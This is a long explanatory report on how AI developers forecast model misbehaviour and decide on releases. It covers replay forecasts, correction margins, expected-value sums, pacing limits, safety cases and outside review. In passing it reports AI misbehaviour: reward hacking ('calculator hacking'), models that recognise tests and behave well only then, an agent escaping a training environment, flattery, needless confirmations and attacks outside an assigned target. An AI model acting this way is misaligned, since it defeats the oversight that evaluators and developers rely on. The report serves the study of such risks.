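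An outsider could use WildChat to notice that a developer's forecast is ten times too low, but not to settle a dispute over a factor of two. WildChat could also help a new company that has no users yet, and perhaps a developer that publishes its models' weights and never sees what people do with them. But the study checked WildChat only against ChatGPT, whose early users produced the data, and it may be a worse guide to other products.

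### What a replay cannot show

The replayed messages were written to the old model, so they contain few requests for things only the new model can do, such as working alone for a day. The study also left out conversations that included file attachments, came from business accounts or other companies' products built on the models, or involved users who had not allowed OpenAI to use their data. Its forecasts may not apply to any of these.

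Another problem is that the new model writes only one reply in each conversation. The old model wrote all the earlier replies, and the user never reacts to the new one. Suppose the new model's replies are slightly more flattering, and people come back every day for a month because of it. A replay would show the extra flattery but not the repeated visits. This may have contributed to the threefold underestimate for emotional reliance. However, in preliminary experiments, Williams and colleagues found no meaningful improvement when they simulated several turns.

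OpenAI also does not expect the method to measure failures that happen less than once in 200,000 messages.

Finding a new kind of misbehaviour takes more cases than measuring a known one. Williams and colleagues assumed that their automated search would notice anything that appeared at least ten times. A behaviour is nearly certain to appear that often only if it is common enough to appear about 20 times on average, which in 200,000 replays is a rate of 1 in 10,000. The search has also had only one real success. In a test run in hindsight, the team found that it would have caught calculator hacking before the release of GPT-5.1.

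### Correcting the next forecast

Decision-makers can use the table to correct a new forecast. All nine errors larger than a factor of 1.5 were underestimates, so an uncorrected forecast is more likely to be far too low than far too high. But multiplying every forecast by 21, to allow for another underestimate as large as the one for calculator hacking, would block the release of almost any model.

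A cheaper precaution is to start from the current model's real rate or the replay forecast, whichever is higher. For GPT-5.4, this would have cut the worst underestimate from a factor of 21 to 3.5, and only three of the 20 rates would have been more than twice the starting figure. It also works on the 18 forecasts of forbidden content for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, where the worst underestimate falls from a factor of about 4 to about 2. The developer can then add a margin slightly above the worst remaining error:

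cautious rate = 3.6 × the higher of the current rate and the forecast.

Suppose a developer will accept at most 25 cases per 100,000 replies. The current model's rate is 8 and the forecast for the new one is 5. The cautious rate is 3.6 times the current rate, or about 29, so the new model fails the condition even though its forecast is only a fifth of the limit. The developer then needs better evidence, more safeguards or a narrower release.

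If the next error came from the same distribution as these 20, it would exceed the largest of them about 1 time in 21. The real risk is probably higher, because all 20 come from one release and may share the same faults. The rule also doesn't account for a new model's improvements until after release. For example, it would not have reflected beforehand that GPT-5.4 asked for needless confirmation less than half as often as GPT-5.2.

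OpenAI now relies more on comparing simulations of the current and new models, since some faults affect both equally and cancel out. A developer can turn this comparison into a forecast by multiplying the current model's real rate by the ratio of the two simulated rates, new to current. For harassment, GPT-5.2's real rate was 56.0, and the simulated rates were 37.6 for GPT-5.2 and 36.5 for GPT-5.4. The corrected forecast for GPT-5.4 is therefore 56.0 × 36.5 ÷ 37.6, or about 54, which is much closer to the real 63.4 than the uncorrected 36.5. But across the nine kinds of forbidden content with published figures, the correction improves four forecasts, worsens four and leaves one unchanged. It is worth calculating, but it doesn't replace the margin.

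Some forecasts need more than a standard margin. Before trusting a forecast rate for behaviour that involves tools, the developer should replay the current model's conversations with that same model and check that the simulation reproduces the known rate. If the simulated rate is off by a factor of ten, the forecast for the new model is unusable. A new kind of misbehaviour has no old rate to fall back on, so the developer should give a low forecast for it little weight.

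The correction also depends on a continuous record, which OpenAI has interrupted once. It changed its simulation so much after GPT-5.5 that it could not fairly check the forecasts it had published for that model. A developer that improves its method can avoid this by running the old version alongside the new one for one release. Other developers can use OpenAI's ratios as a first guess, but their software and users are different, so they should calculate their own ratios as soon as they have a release to check.

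## Weigh full release, delay and limited release

A corrected forecast gives a rough estimate of the harm to expect from releasing a model. The decision to release it also depends on how wrong the forecast could be, what people would gain from the model, and what the developer could learn by waiting or by starting with a few users. The worked examples below combine these factors with simple arithmetic. Their figures are invented, and a unit of benefit or harm could stand for money, lives or anything else that puts the two on one scale.

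### Uncertainty raises the expected harm

Suppose tests predict that a model will cause 2,000 incidents in its first year. The developer has corrected this figure as well as it can, and thinks the figure is as likely to be too high as too low. The developer should still plan for more than 2,000 incidents, because the true number could be tens of thousands above the prediction but at most 2,000 below it.

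A lognormal distribution describes this kind of error. It is a bell curve on a scale where each step multiplies the underestimation ratio instead of adding to it. Let the median ratio be 1, with a 5% chance that the ratio exceeds 10. On a bell curve, 5% of outcomes lie more than 1.645 standard deviations above the middle, so the standard deviation of the ratio's logarithm is

σ = ln 10 ÷ 1.645 = 1.40.

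The mean of such a distribution is its median times e^(σ²/2). Here that is

1 × e^(1.40² ÷ 2) ≈ 2.66,

so the developer should expect about 2,000 × 2.66 ≈ 5,300 incidents.

The true number has a 76% chance of being lower than that. The average is high because the 5% of cases with a ratio above 10 contribute about 40% of the expected harm. Developers know least about these cases. If the ratio has a 5% chance of exceeding 5 instead of 10, the expected number falls to about 3,200, and if it has a 5% chance of exceeding 20, the number rises to about 10,500. The example is plausible because OpenAI's 20 ratios for GPT-5.4 were also skewed, with a median of 1.2 and a mean of 2.4.

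This average has a different purpose from the cautious rate that a developer compares with a preset limit. If a developer uses the cautious rate to calculate expected harm and then multiplies by 2.66, it counts the same uncertainty twice.

### Comparing the choices

Now suppose that a full release would bring 50 units of benefit. There is a 95% chance that the model is about as safe as it looks and does 10 units of harm. There is a 5% chance that the tests missed something serious and it does 1,000. On average, a full release is worth

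50 − (0.95 × 10 + 0.05 × 1,000) = 50 − 59.5 = −9.5.

Cancelling the model is worth 0, so it is the better choice of the two, even though the model would probably do five times as much good as harm. If *p* is the probability of the bad case, the value of a full release is

50 − 10(1 − *p*) − 1,000*p* = 40 − 990*p*,

which is positive only when *p* is below 40 ÷ 990, or about 4%.

The developer could instead remove the riskiest functions. Suppose this keeps 30 of the 50 units of benefit and lowers the harm to 6 units in the good case and 200 in the bad one. The limited release is then worth 30 − 0.95 × 6 − 0.05 × 200 = 14.3. This is better than cancelling, even if the developer learns nothing from the release, because the restriction removes far more expected harm than benefit. But if users can get round the restriction, so that the harm in the bad case is still 1,000 units, the value falls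 to −25.7, which is worse than a full release.

### What a test is worth

The developer could also run another test before deciding. Suppose the test passes 99% of good models and catches 90% of bad ones. If the model passes, the probability that it is bad falls from 5% to

(0.05 × 0.10) ÷ (0.05 × 0.10 + 0.95 × 0.99) ≈ 0.5%,

and a full release is then worth about 35 units. If the test catches only 20% of bad models, a pass lowers the probability much less:

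(0.05 × 0.80) ÷ (0.05 × 0.80 + 0.95 × 0.99) ≈ 4.1%.

This is still just above the break-even point, so the developer should not release the model fully whether it passes or fails the test. The test therefore has no value for this decision.

The value of the better test can be worked out before anyone runs it. The developer would release 99% of good models, gaining 40 units each time, and 10% of bad ones, losing 950:

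0.95 × 0.99 × 40 − 0.05 × 0.10 × 950 ≈ 32.9.

A developer whose only alternative is to cancel should therefore be willing to lose up to about 33 units by running this test, including losses from the delay. A perfect test would be worth 38 units, so catching the first 90% of bad models provides most of the value.

Two weak tests can be enough to justify full release if they miss different bad models. If the tests are independent and each catches 20% of bad models, a model that passes both has a 3.3% chance of being bad, and fully releasing it is worth about 7 units. If both tests miss the same models, passing the second adds no evidence that the model is safe.

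The catch rate also depends on whether the model recognises the test. Suppose a test would catch 90% of bad models that did not recognise it, but 78% of bad models do recognise it and behave well. The test then catches 0.22 × 90%, or about 20%, of bad models, which is just low enough to make it worthless for this decision. Kovařík and colleagues illustrate the effect on expected harm with a coding assistant. They assume 10,000 uses after release, in which an untrustworthy assistant would write insecure code about 100 times. After 1,000 clean tests, the expected number of insecure programs is 0.005 if the assistant cannot recognise tests, but 50 if it can.

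Developers rarely know a test's catch rate. They can estimate it by training some models to have a hidden fault and counting how many the test catches, but a planted fault may be easier to find than one that arises by accident.

### What a trial is worth

Instead of running another test, the developer could release the model to 1% of its users and stop if it sees the bad case. Suppose the trial brings 1% of the benefit and harm of a full release, and would reveal a bad model 90% of the time. A bad model that the trial reveals costs 1% of 950, or 9.5 units, while one that it misses goes on to cost the full 950. The trial is worth

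0.95 × 40 − 0.05 × (0.90 × 9.5 + 0.10 × 950) ≈ 32.8.

Running the trial first turns the 9.5-unit loss from an immediate full release into a gain of about 33 units. The trial is worth running only if it reveals the bad case at least about 20% of the time. How often it does depends on how many people take part, how long it lasts and what the developer measures.

| Choice when the bad case has a 5% chance | Expected value |
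|---|---|
| Release fully now | −9.5 |
| Cancel | 0 |
| Release without the riskiest functions | 14.3 |
| Test that catches 20% of bad models, then full release after a pass | −0.4 |
| Test that catches 90% of bad models, then full release after a pass | 32.9 |
| Trial with 1% of users that reveals the bad case 90% of the time, then full release | 32.8 |

The table leaves out the cost of the test or trial and the time it takes. The good test and the trial come out almost equal, but the trial exposes real people to the model and can reveal harms that nobody thought to test for.

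A trial with 1% of users also does not always limit the harm to 1% of what a full release would cause. It is reasonable to assume that it does for bad medical advice, where each user adds a little risk, but one person trying to build a weapon could do all the damage alone. If such a person is certain to be in the trial group, the bad case causes 1,000 units of harm during the trial, and the trial is worth about −12. That is slightly worse than a full release, because the developer withdraws the model after the harm has happened, which ends the benefits without undoing the harm. For harms like this, the developer should choose the trial's users instead of picking them at random.

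### Where the sums break down

The 5% chance of a serious missed fault is an assumption, not a measurement. At 3%, the full release would gain 10.3 units instead of losing 9.5, and no evidence available before a release can reliably show which figure is right. A team that wants to launch will probably find 3% more convincing. Reporting the break-even point is therefore more honest than reporting the result. A reviewer can dispute the claim that "release is worthwhile only if the chance of a serious missed fault is below 4%", and people with no stake in the launch can each write down their own estimate of that chance before they hear anyone else's.

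A developer cannot take back a model's weights after publishing them, but if it waits, it can still release the model next month. Waiting therefore has extra value whenever new evidence is likely to arrive soon, and a calculation that compares only "release" and "cancel" leaves this value out.

Extreme outcomes can also dominate the calculation. If someone adds a 1 in 100,000 chance of 100 million units of harm, the expected harm rises by 1,000 units, which outweighs everything else in the table. Someone else can then add a 1 in 100,000 chance that the model leads to a discovery worth 200 million units. Neither can support their probability, yet the decision depends on whichever estimate was added last. In some cases, the expected harm has no finite value. For example, if a harm ten times as large is always exactly ten times as rare, each tenfold step adds the same amount to the expected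 harm, so the total grows without limit.

Finally, a sum of gains and losses doesn't show who gets them. The person whose project Mythos 5 attacked during the British security test had not asked to take part and gained nothing from it. If users get 50 units of benefit and strangers suffer 40 of harm, the total is positive, but the strangers have good reason to object. OpenAI accepted the general point in 2023. Its *Governance of superintelligence* argued that decisions about deploying the most powerful systems need strong public oversight, but admitted that the company did not yet know how to design a process for people around the world to make those decisions democratically. Until such a process exists, a developer can at least report the harm to non-users separately and set a limit on it that applies however much users benefit.

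### Expected value or precaution

The sums above use expected-value reasoning, which picks the option with the best average result. A precautionary rule instead rules out certain risks, whatever the benefit. Both appear in company policy. Anthropic uses expected-value reasoning, without the sums, when it promises to explain in its risk reports whether, and why, the benefits justify the risks it has identified. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Lehane (2026), OpenAI's chief of global affairs, gives a precautionary rule that the company will slow or stop systems it cannot sufficiently safeguard when going ahead would pose an unacceptable risk. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, took a stricter precautionary line in November on superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. In Constantin (2026), *OpenAI wants limits on how much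 smarter than people AI can get*, they say they would rather never build it than give up humanity's control over its future.

The best argument for using expected value is that every option carries risk, including delay. A rule that forbids any action that might cause serious harm would forbid releasing a medical model that might give fatal advice, and also forbid withholding it from patients it might save. Someone has to compare the two risks, and with an expected-value calculation they have to show how they did it. The result also changes with evidence about how likely each outcome is. Under the strictest form of precaution, only the worst outcome counts. If the loss could reach 950 units from a wrong release but only 40 from a wrong cancellation, this rule would reject the release, even if the bad case had a one in a billion chance.

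The best argument for precaution is that probabilities like the 3% and 5% above can be guesses. If the people guessing want to release the model, their calculation will tend to favor release. A rule that they agreed on before testing is harder to bend, and outsiders can check whether they followed it. Averages also suit decisions that people make many times, because gains can then offset losses. A developer might release a hundred models and come out ahead, but not if one of them causes a disaster that prevents any further releases.

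These arguments apply to different harms, so a developer can use both methods. Expected value suits harms that are frequent, measurable and reversible, such as bad advice or unauthorised purchases, and a fixed limit suits catastrophic ones. The developer can then calculate how much expected value the limit gives up. In the example, a rule that forbids release whenever the bad case is more than 1% likely gives up at most 40 − 990 × 0.01 ≈ 30 units on any one model. A developer may reasonably accept that loss to protect against its own optimism, but it should know how large the loss could be when it sets the rule.

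### The case against waiting

Delay postpones a model's benefits, which rarely appear in a safety report. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and Brockman list scientific discovery, new businesses, treatments for disease and defence against cyber threats among the benefits of AI.

A developer can work out how long a delay is worthwhile. Suppose the bad case has a 2% chance, so that an immediate full release is worth 40 − 990 × 0.02 = 20.2. If the test that catches 90% of bad models took no time, running it first would raise the value to 36.9. Now suppose the model will be useful for a year before a better one replaces it, with its benefits and harms spread evenly over the year. A delay of *m* months then leaves

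36.9 × (1 − *m* ÷ 12),

which stays above 20.2 for about five months. For the test that catches 20%, the value with no delay is only 23.6, and waiting is worthwhile for less than two months. Whether to delay thus depends mainly on what the developer will learn in the meantime. A delay in which nobody runs an informative test has a cost and no benefit, unless outsiders use the time to prepare.

Preparation matters most in cybersecurity. Lehane cites Brockman's idea of a "defenders window", a limited period in which the most advanced models can help people fix important systems before powerful means of attack become widespread. If a developer holds back its model during this period, a competitor's model or an open one may reach attackers before the defenders have finished. This is a good argument for early access, but mostly for defenders. Attackers can use the same model to find flaws, so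 a full release would give defenders no head start. A developer can give the model to operators of important systems first, with strict identity checks, and release it more widely once they have had time to make repairs.

Developers can also learn some things only from a model's use. OpenAI discovered how badly it had underestimated calculator hacking by comparing its forecast with real conversations, which a developer can't do if it never releases the model. However, developers can learn many of the same things from a small release, so this too is a stronger reason against withholding a model entirely than for releasing it to everyone.

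Holding back a model can also cost the developer revenue. In September, an AI agent broke out of a closed training environment at OpenAI, and the company temporarily stopped training and testing its strongest models. According to Constantin, OpenAI says the pause came "at a real competitive cost". A decision-maker should weigh the developer's loss separately from the public's. If customers switch to a similar model from another company, the developer loses revenue but the customers lose little. The public loses more if the competitor is also less careful, and developers often use that possibility to justify going ahead.

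### Harm that would happen anyway

Marginal risk is the extra harm a release would cause, given what others have already released. If anyone can download a model that explains how to carry out some attack, a new model that refuses to explain it may prevent little harm. A decision-maker who ignores this will overestimate how much harm withholding the model would prevent.

The argument is sound only if the two models are really comparable. The new one may be better at the dangerous task, easier to use or available to a hundred times as many people. The benefit also needs the same treatment as the harm. Suppose a competitor's model already provides 80% of the benefit in the earlier example and causes 90% of the harm. The new model then adds 10 units of benefit, and either 1 or 100 units of harm:

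10 − (0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × 100) ≈ 4.

A developer that discounted only the harm would calculate a value of 50 − 5.95 ≈ 44, eleven times as much. If the competitor's model replaced 90% of both the benefit and the harm, the release would be worth −0.95, a tenth of the original −9.5. Competition changes whether a release is worthwhile only when it replaces more of the harm than of the benefit. A developer relying on marginal risk should have to show that competition does so.

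Since April 2025, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has allowed the company to lower its own requirements in an area of capability if another developer releases a model with High or Critical capability in that area without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm rigorously that this has happened, conclude that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and announce the change publicly. Its safeguards must also stay more protective than the other developer's.

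Anthropic's policy also allows the argument, but with conditions. If the company considers the industry's overall risk high and goes ahead partly because its own model adds little to it, it must compare its models and safeguards with those of competitors in its risk report and describe how the comparison affected the decision. It must also set out the benefits of continuing and what it did to warn the public and encourage regulation. Anthropic promises to acknowledge when a model poses significant risk in absolute terms, even if it adds little to the total. This promise is especially valuable because a reader who sees only the marginal figure could conclude that the situation is safe, when the figure is small only because other companies' models already pose similar risks.

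An appendix to the policy covers the opposite question of when competitors' behaviour obliges Anthropic to wait. It commits the company to delay in two situations, both involving models that cross its threshold for automated AI research:

- Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model. It then delays until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
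- Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make that argument. It then delays until its own protections are at least as good as theirs.

Anthropic declared its threshold for automated research met in November, so these clauses may soon matter. But they don't cover what is probably the most likely situation, in which several companies are close together and at least one is careless or secretive. Anthropic may still choose to pause in that case, but it has not promised to. Neither commitment to delay applies if Anthropic cannot tell what its competitors are doing. This reverses the usual burden of proof for dangerous capabilities, which requires a developer to add safeguards if it cannot tell whether a model is dangerous.

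### When every developer cites the others

The main objection to judging releases by marginal risk is that every developer can use it to justify a release at once. Suppose five companies have similar models. The first release creates a 10% chance of a catastrophe, and each later one adds 0.1 percentage points, since anyone who wants to misuse such a model can already get one. After all five releases, the risk is 10.4%. Each company can then truthfully say that withdrawing its model would lower the risk by only 0.1 points. These reductions add up to 0.5 points, which leaves 9.9 points that no company counts as its responsibility.

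Even the company that released first could have argued that the others were about to release anyway. Each company's forecast that its competitors will release then helps bring those releases about. Developers could weaken this loop by counting only models that others have already released. Anthropic's definition of marginal risk analysis refers to risks that other systems "unavoidably" pose, which could support this approach, but the policy does not explicitly exclude models that are only expected.

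OpenAI's requirement to stay more protective than the other developer prevents the worst outcome, in which each company matches the lowest standard it can find, but safeguards could still decline slowly. If every company had the same clause, each could lower its safeguards to slightly above those of the next most careful company, and the least careful company, which might have no policy at all, would set the level for everyone. Anthropic cites almost the same concern, that the weakest developers would set the pace, to explain why it stopped promising to pause alone.

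If all five companies agreed to hold back, the first one to release would be responsible for the whole 10%, so it could no longer call its contribution small. A company that delayed would also lose fewer customers, because customers would have no better model to switch to. One company outside the agreement could undo much of this, but a partial agreement would still help if that company's models were well behind.

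### Proposals for shared limits

In late 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic began to discuss in public what such an agreement could measure. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), proposed using perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. A language model gives a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. Its log-perplexity is the average of −ln *q* over a text, where *q* is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. Lower scores are better, and a model that always gave the right token a probability of one half would score −ln 0.5 ≈ 0.69. Developers measure this after pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from a vast amount of text, and also call it pretraining loss.

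Pachocki expected new "transformative capabilities" to appear at scores of about 0.68 to 0.70, but did not know what they would be. He also expected models to become more aware of tests and harder to audit. He proposed that developers commit not to cross a common limit, based on perplexity and other measurements, until they reached a concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring AI. One such milestone would be a successor to the monitors that read a model's written reasoning. Altman and Brockman endorsed the idea eight days later. They argued that developers should have to show that their safeguards were adequate before passing each capability threshold, and that the limits could loosen as safety methods and human abilities improved.

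Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, objected that OpenAI's and Anthropic's scores are not comparable, because Anthropic's models split text into many more tokens. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, each with a total loss of 70, but one splits it into 100 tokens and the other into 140. The first scores 0.70 per token and the second 0.50. If the limit were 0.70, the second model would appear to have passed it when the first had only reached it. Developers could remove this difference by dividing the total loss by the number of characters instead, but they would still have to test on the same text and make sure no model had seen it in training.

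Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December with *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, in which he published Anthropic's own loss curve and offered to work on shared measures. He considered loss an excellent research tool but saw three drawbacks to using it as a limit, the most important being that it ignores reinforcement learning, a later stage of training by trial and reward. 凤凰网's Chinese news report, *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), gives his figures. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same loss but scored 127 and 142.5 on an overall measure of capability. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored 137 to o3's 149, so a limit on loss would have stopped the less capable model first.

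A competitor chose these examples, but other evidence supports them. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) reads OpenAI's graph as showing little difference in pretraining between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years apart. A limit based on perplexity alone would have missed almost all of OpenAI's progress in that time. It would catch more now, because pretraining has improved sharply since GPT-5.3. Mowshowitz also mentions a concern that the shape of the curve could partly reflect measurement error, and OpenAI concedes that it tested on a small amount of text.

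Kaplan also warned that developers could cheat with almost no effort, by changing the training so that the loss looks worse while the model stays as capable. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, make a similar point using the example of a model that never uses the letter Z. It could be extremely capable but would predict ordinary text badly, so it would appear to be far from the limit. They still support a perplexity limit as one part of a larger agreement. They think it is harder to cheat than a requirement to write a convincing safety case, because it at least involves a definite number.

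Kaplan also worried that a limit on pretraining would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which he thinks is more likely to teach models to act against human intentions. According to 凤凰网, Anthropic has thousands of environments for this kind of training and evidence that faulty ones contributed to some recent incidents. A badly chosen limit could therefore make models less trustworthy at any given level of ability. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, reports that Kaplan also said companies could spend the waiting time finding better ways to train. Alongside loss, Kaplan proposed tracking the finished model's overall capability, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research.

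A limit could also apply to companies' activities rather than their models' test scores. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, suggest restricting the computing power that companies use to make AI more capable. They would count doubtful cases as capability work, ignore activities that use little computing power, and exempt many kinds of safety work and outside access. This would cover reinforcement learning as well as pretraining, but someone would have to inspect how each company uses its machines and settle disputes about what counts as safety research.

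Despite their argument about perplexity, both companies want shared measures and tie further progress to people's ability to oversee AI. Downes (2026), in *People must remain in control of the future*, dismissed Altman and Brockman's essay as a fancy way of saying that there are no limits. This is too harsh on the proposal as a whole, because Pachocki's version includes a measure and an example of a milestone, and OpenAI gave competitors useful information by publishing its scores. But the criticism is fair in that the proposal does not bind anyone today. As Constantin observes, the essay does not say where the first limit should be, who would check that companies respect it, or what would happen to a company that did not. A developer deciding on a release in December 2026 therefore cannot assume that its competitors will wait, or honestly claim that they are certain to release.

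## Put the argument in writing and have outsiders check it

By this point a developer may have hundreds of pages of test results and forecasts, but no written explanation of why this evidence makes the model safe enough to release. The results can also conflict. In OpenAI's tests, Astra never attacked systems outside its assigned target, while AISI found that it did so more often than earlier models. Someone has to explain which result applies to the product people will use. In a safety case, the developer writes out that explanation so that others can check it.

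In September, OpenAI published its own definitions of a safety claim and a safety case, which Constantin (2026) summarises in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*. A safety claim is a specific assertion about a model that evidence can test. It should name the risks and conditions it covers, its assumptions and its limits. A safety case joins such claims into one argument and states the uncertainties and the risk that remains. Builders of aircraft and nuclear plants already make safety cases. OpenAI concedes that it will be hard to make them as rigorous for AI, because new abilities emerge with each generation of models.

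### A short safety case

Suppose a developer wants to argue that a new chatbot will cause at most 1,000 serious incidents a month. (The figures here are invented.) The developer first has to define a serious incident, for example as a reply with medical advice that could put someone in hospital. It then describes the setting: this version of the model, in the company's own chat product, without tools, with a monitor that blocks dangerous replies. The claim depends on four sub-claims.

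| Sub-claim | Evidence | Remaining doubt |
|---|---|---|
| 1. In replayed conversations, the model gives dangerous advice at most 26 times in a million | Graders found 40 cases in 2 million replays, which gives a 95% upper limit of 26 per million | Graders may miss bad advice that sounds expert |
| 2. Real users get dangerous advice from the model no more often than the replays predict | Most forecasts for the previous model were close | **This step fails if the tests understate harm** |
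| 3. The monitor blocks 90% of dangerous replies | It blocked 1,800 of 2,000 that testers drew out of the model | Dangerous replies in ordinary use may look different |
| 4. People hold at most 200 million conversations a month | The company's traffic forecast | A popular launch could exceed it |

If all four hold, the number of incidents a month is at most

200 × 26 × 0.10 = 520.

The claim allows 1,000 incidents, so it holds for an underestimation ratio of up to 1,000 ÷ 520 ≈ 1.9. That margin is small, since five of the ratios were higher when OpenAI forecast 20 kinds of misbehaviour for GPT-5.4. The third sub-claim is just as fragile, because a monitor that blocks 80% of dangerous replies instead of 90% lets through twice as many, raising the total from 520 to 1,040 incidents.

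With the argument written out, a reviewer can see that most of the effort should go into the second and third steps, whereas a reader who saw only "40 failures in 2 million" and "the monitor blocks 90%" would probably feel reassured. The people who watch the model after release also get a limit to check against. The claim is false if the model writes more than 1,000 ÷ (200 × 0.10) = 50 dangerous replies per million before the monitor acts.

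### What developers write now

The most common document is the system card, which mainly lists tests and their results. Anthropic's risk reports are closer to safety cases. Anthropic promises to publish one every three to six months, covering how each kind of catastrophe could happen, the evidence about its models, the safeguards in place and the remaining risk. It also promises to report where its practice differed from what the previous report described. If a model released between reports is significantly more capable than earlier ones, Anthropic publishes a separate analysis.

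The second report, from August 2026, was 186 pages long. According to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic raised its risk rating in two of four areas, though neither went above "low". One was help with known chemical and biological weapons, where Anthropic disclosed an eleven-month gap in its classifiers, the filters that detect dangerous requests. Any earlier argument that assumed those filters worked fully was wrong for that period, and nobody had noticed. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz writes that he had been sceptical of these reports but changed his mind because Anthropic revealed alarming things it did not have to disclose.

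OpenAI's guidelines of September 2026 deal with training, not release. The company thinks it should have structured safety documents before continuing any large run of reinforcement learning, and calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star". *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a Chinese news report by 卜, gives the details. The documents should cover how the training avoids teaching bad behaviour and how OpenAI contains and monitors the model. A colleague from outside the training team writes a dissenting report. The head of safety, the chief scientist and a research leader then review the case, and any one of them can stop the run. If someone later finds a problem that could invalidate the case, such as a security hole, OpenAI must be ready to pause every run that depends on that case. The company was still putting these rules into practice when it published them.

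### Results with and without safeguards

A developer whose argument relies on safeguards needs to measure what the model can do without them and how often it still does so with them on. Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025) at FAR.AI, an AI safety research organisation, argue in *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* that developers should publish both measurements. They divide the possible results into four combinations, each supporting a different decision.

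| | The model reliably refuses dangerous requests | The model often complies |
|---|---|---|
| **It has no dangerous ability** | Probably safe to release, even with published weights | Possibly safe now, but the next model will need better safeguards |
| **It has a dangerous ability** | Possibly safe through the developer's own service, if nobody can steal the weights or get round the refusals | Hold it back until the safeguards improve |

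If a developer publishes only one of the two results, readers will know the model's row or its column, but not both. A web summary of the paper, *Mind the Mitigation Gap* (2025), shows why this matters with four models of the time. OpenAI's o1 and GPT-4o both answered 70% to 75% of questions correctly on a test of hazardous chemistry knowledge. But when the researchers rewrote the questions as requests an attacker might make, GPT-4o complied with half of them and o1 with fewer than 15%. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro also complied with fewer than 15%, but it answered only 45% of the knowledge questions correctly. So although o1 and Gemini had similar refusal rates, a failure of o1's safeguards would matter much more.

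The researchers had no access to versions without safeguards, so they measured knowledge with questions mild enough not to trigger a refusal. They also picked their cut-off scores arbitrarily, so the exercise illustrates the method and does not rate the models. They found that most outside evaluators could also test only versions with safeguards. AISI has since tested Mythos 5 and Astra with safeguards off, so developers can arrange this when they choose to. Sometimes they must first train a "helpful-only" version, because the model learns to refuse during its ordinary training.

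### What outside reviewers catch

OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) gives protection against blind spots as one reason for inviting outsiders. METR's reviews of Anthropic contain several examples. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research, based partly on a survey of how its staff used the model. METR (2026) found in May that the survey's sample was too small, its answer options were too coarse and its framing was poor. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no".

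The more important criticism was that Anthropic's argument addressed whether AI could replace researchers but overlooked the possibility that AI might greatly speed up research well before then. By November, whether the company's models could do this had become the main question about them.

METR agreed that the risk was very low, but it would probably have disagreed if it had relied on Anthropic's evidence alone. It agreed because of its own tests of the model and because there were no public reports of Opus 4.6 automating a key field. A reviewer who judges the argument separately from the conclusion, as METR did, is more useful than one who only approves or rejects, because a developer may use the same weak argument again for a model that is dangerous.

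METR also guards against undisclosed corrections. When Anthropic revised the report after seeing the criticism, METR published reviews of both versions and recommended the first. METR (2026) had done the same in March with a report on sabotage by Opus 4.6.

Outsiders cannot do any of this without internal data, time and permission to publish. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* for METR after seeing the internal version of the August report but none of the underlying data. Anthropic could have vetoed their review, but it redacted nothing, and they changed none of their conclusions. They expect different terms in future.

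### The August report and the missing evidence

METR's other review of the August report was much more thorough. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic. They interviewed about 15 employees and examined internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and AI use. They concluded that Anthropic's models were probably improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, though 1.3 or 3 times as fast would not have surprised them. They guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration.

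The factor of two matters because it is also Anthropic's threshold for automated research. In the public version of the August report, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, but by less than a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes how Anthropic was less certain in the private version, where it put its central estimate just below two and said that exceeding two overall "seems plausible". METR calculated from the private figures that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

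The public sentence was true of the central estimate, which Anthropic thought was more likely too high than too low. But a reader would have assumed that the company was still below the threshold, when the measurement was too imprecise to show that. Nobody outside could have noticed this without seeing the private version. The day after METR published, Cotra (2026) concluded in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. Cotra works at METR but wrote in a personal capacity and had not seen the private evidence. Anthropic declared the threshold met four days later.

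METR's estimate is uncertain too. Anthropic's models' scores on the company's version of a general capability index had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. Either Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

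Readers can't settle this for themselves, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) quotes Anthropic's reason, which was to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR could still publish its overall conclusions about risk, state whether they depended on redacted material, and list much of what it had to leave out.

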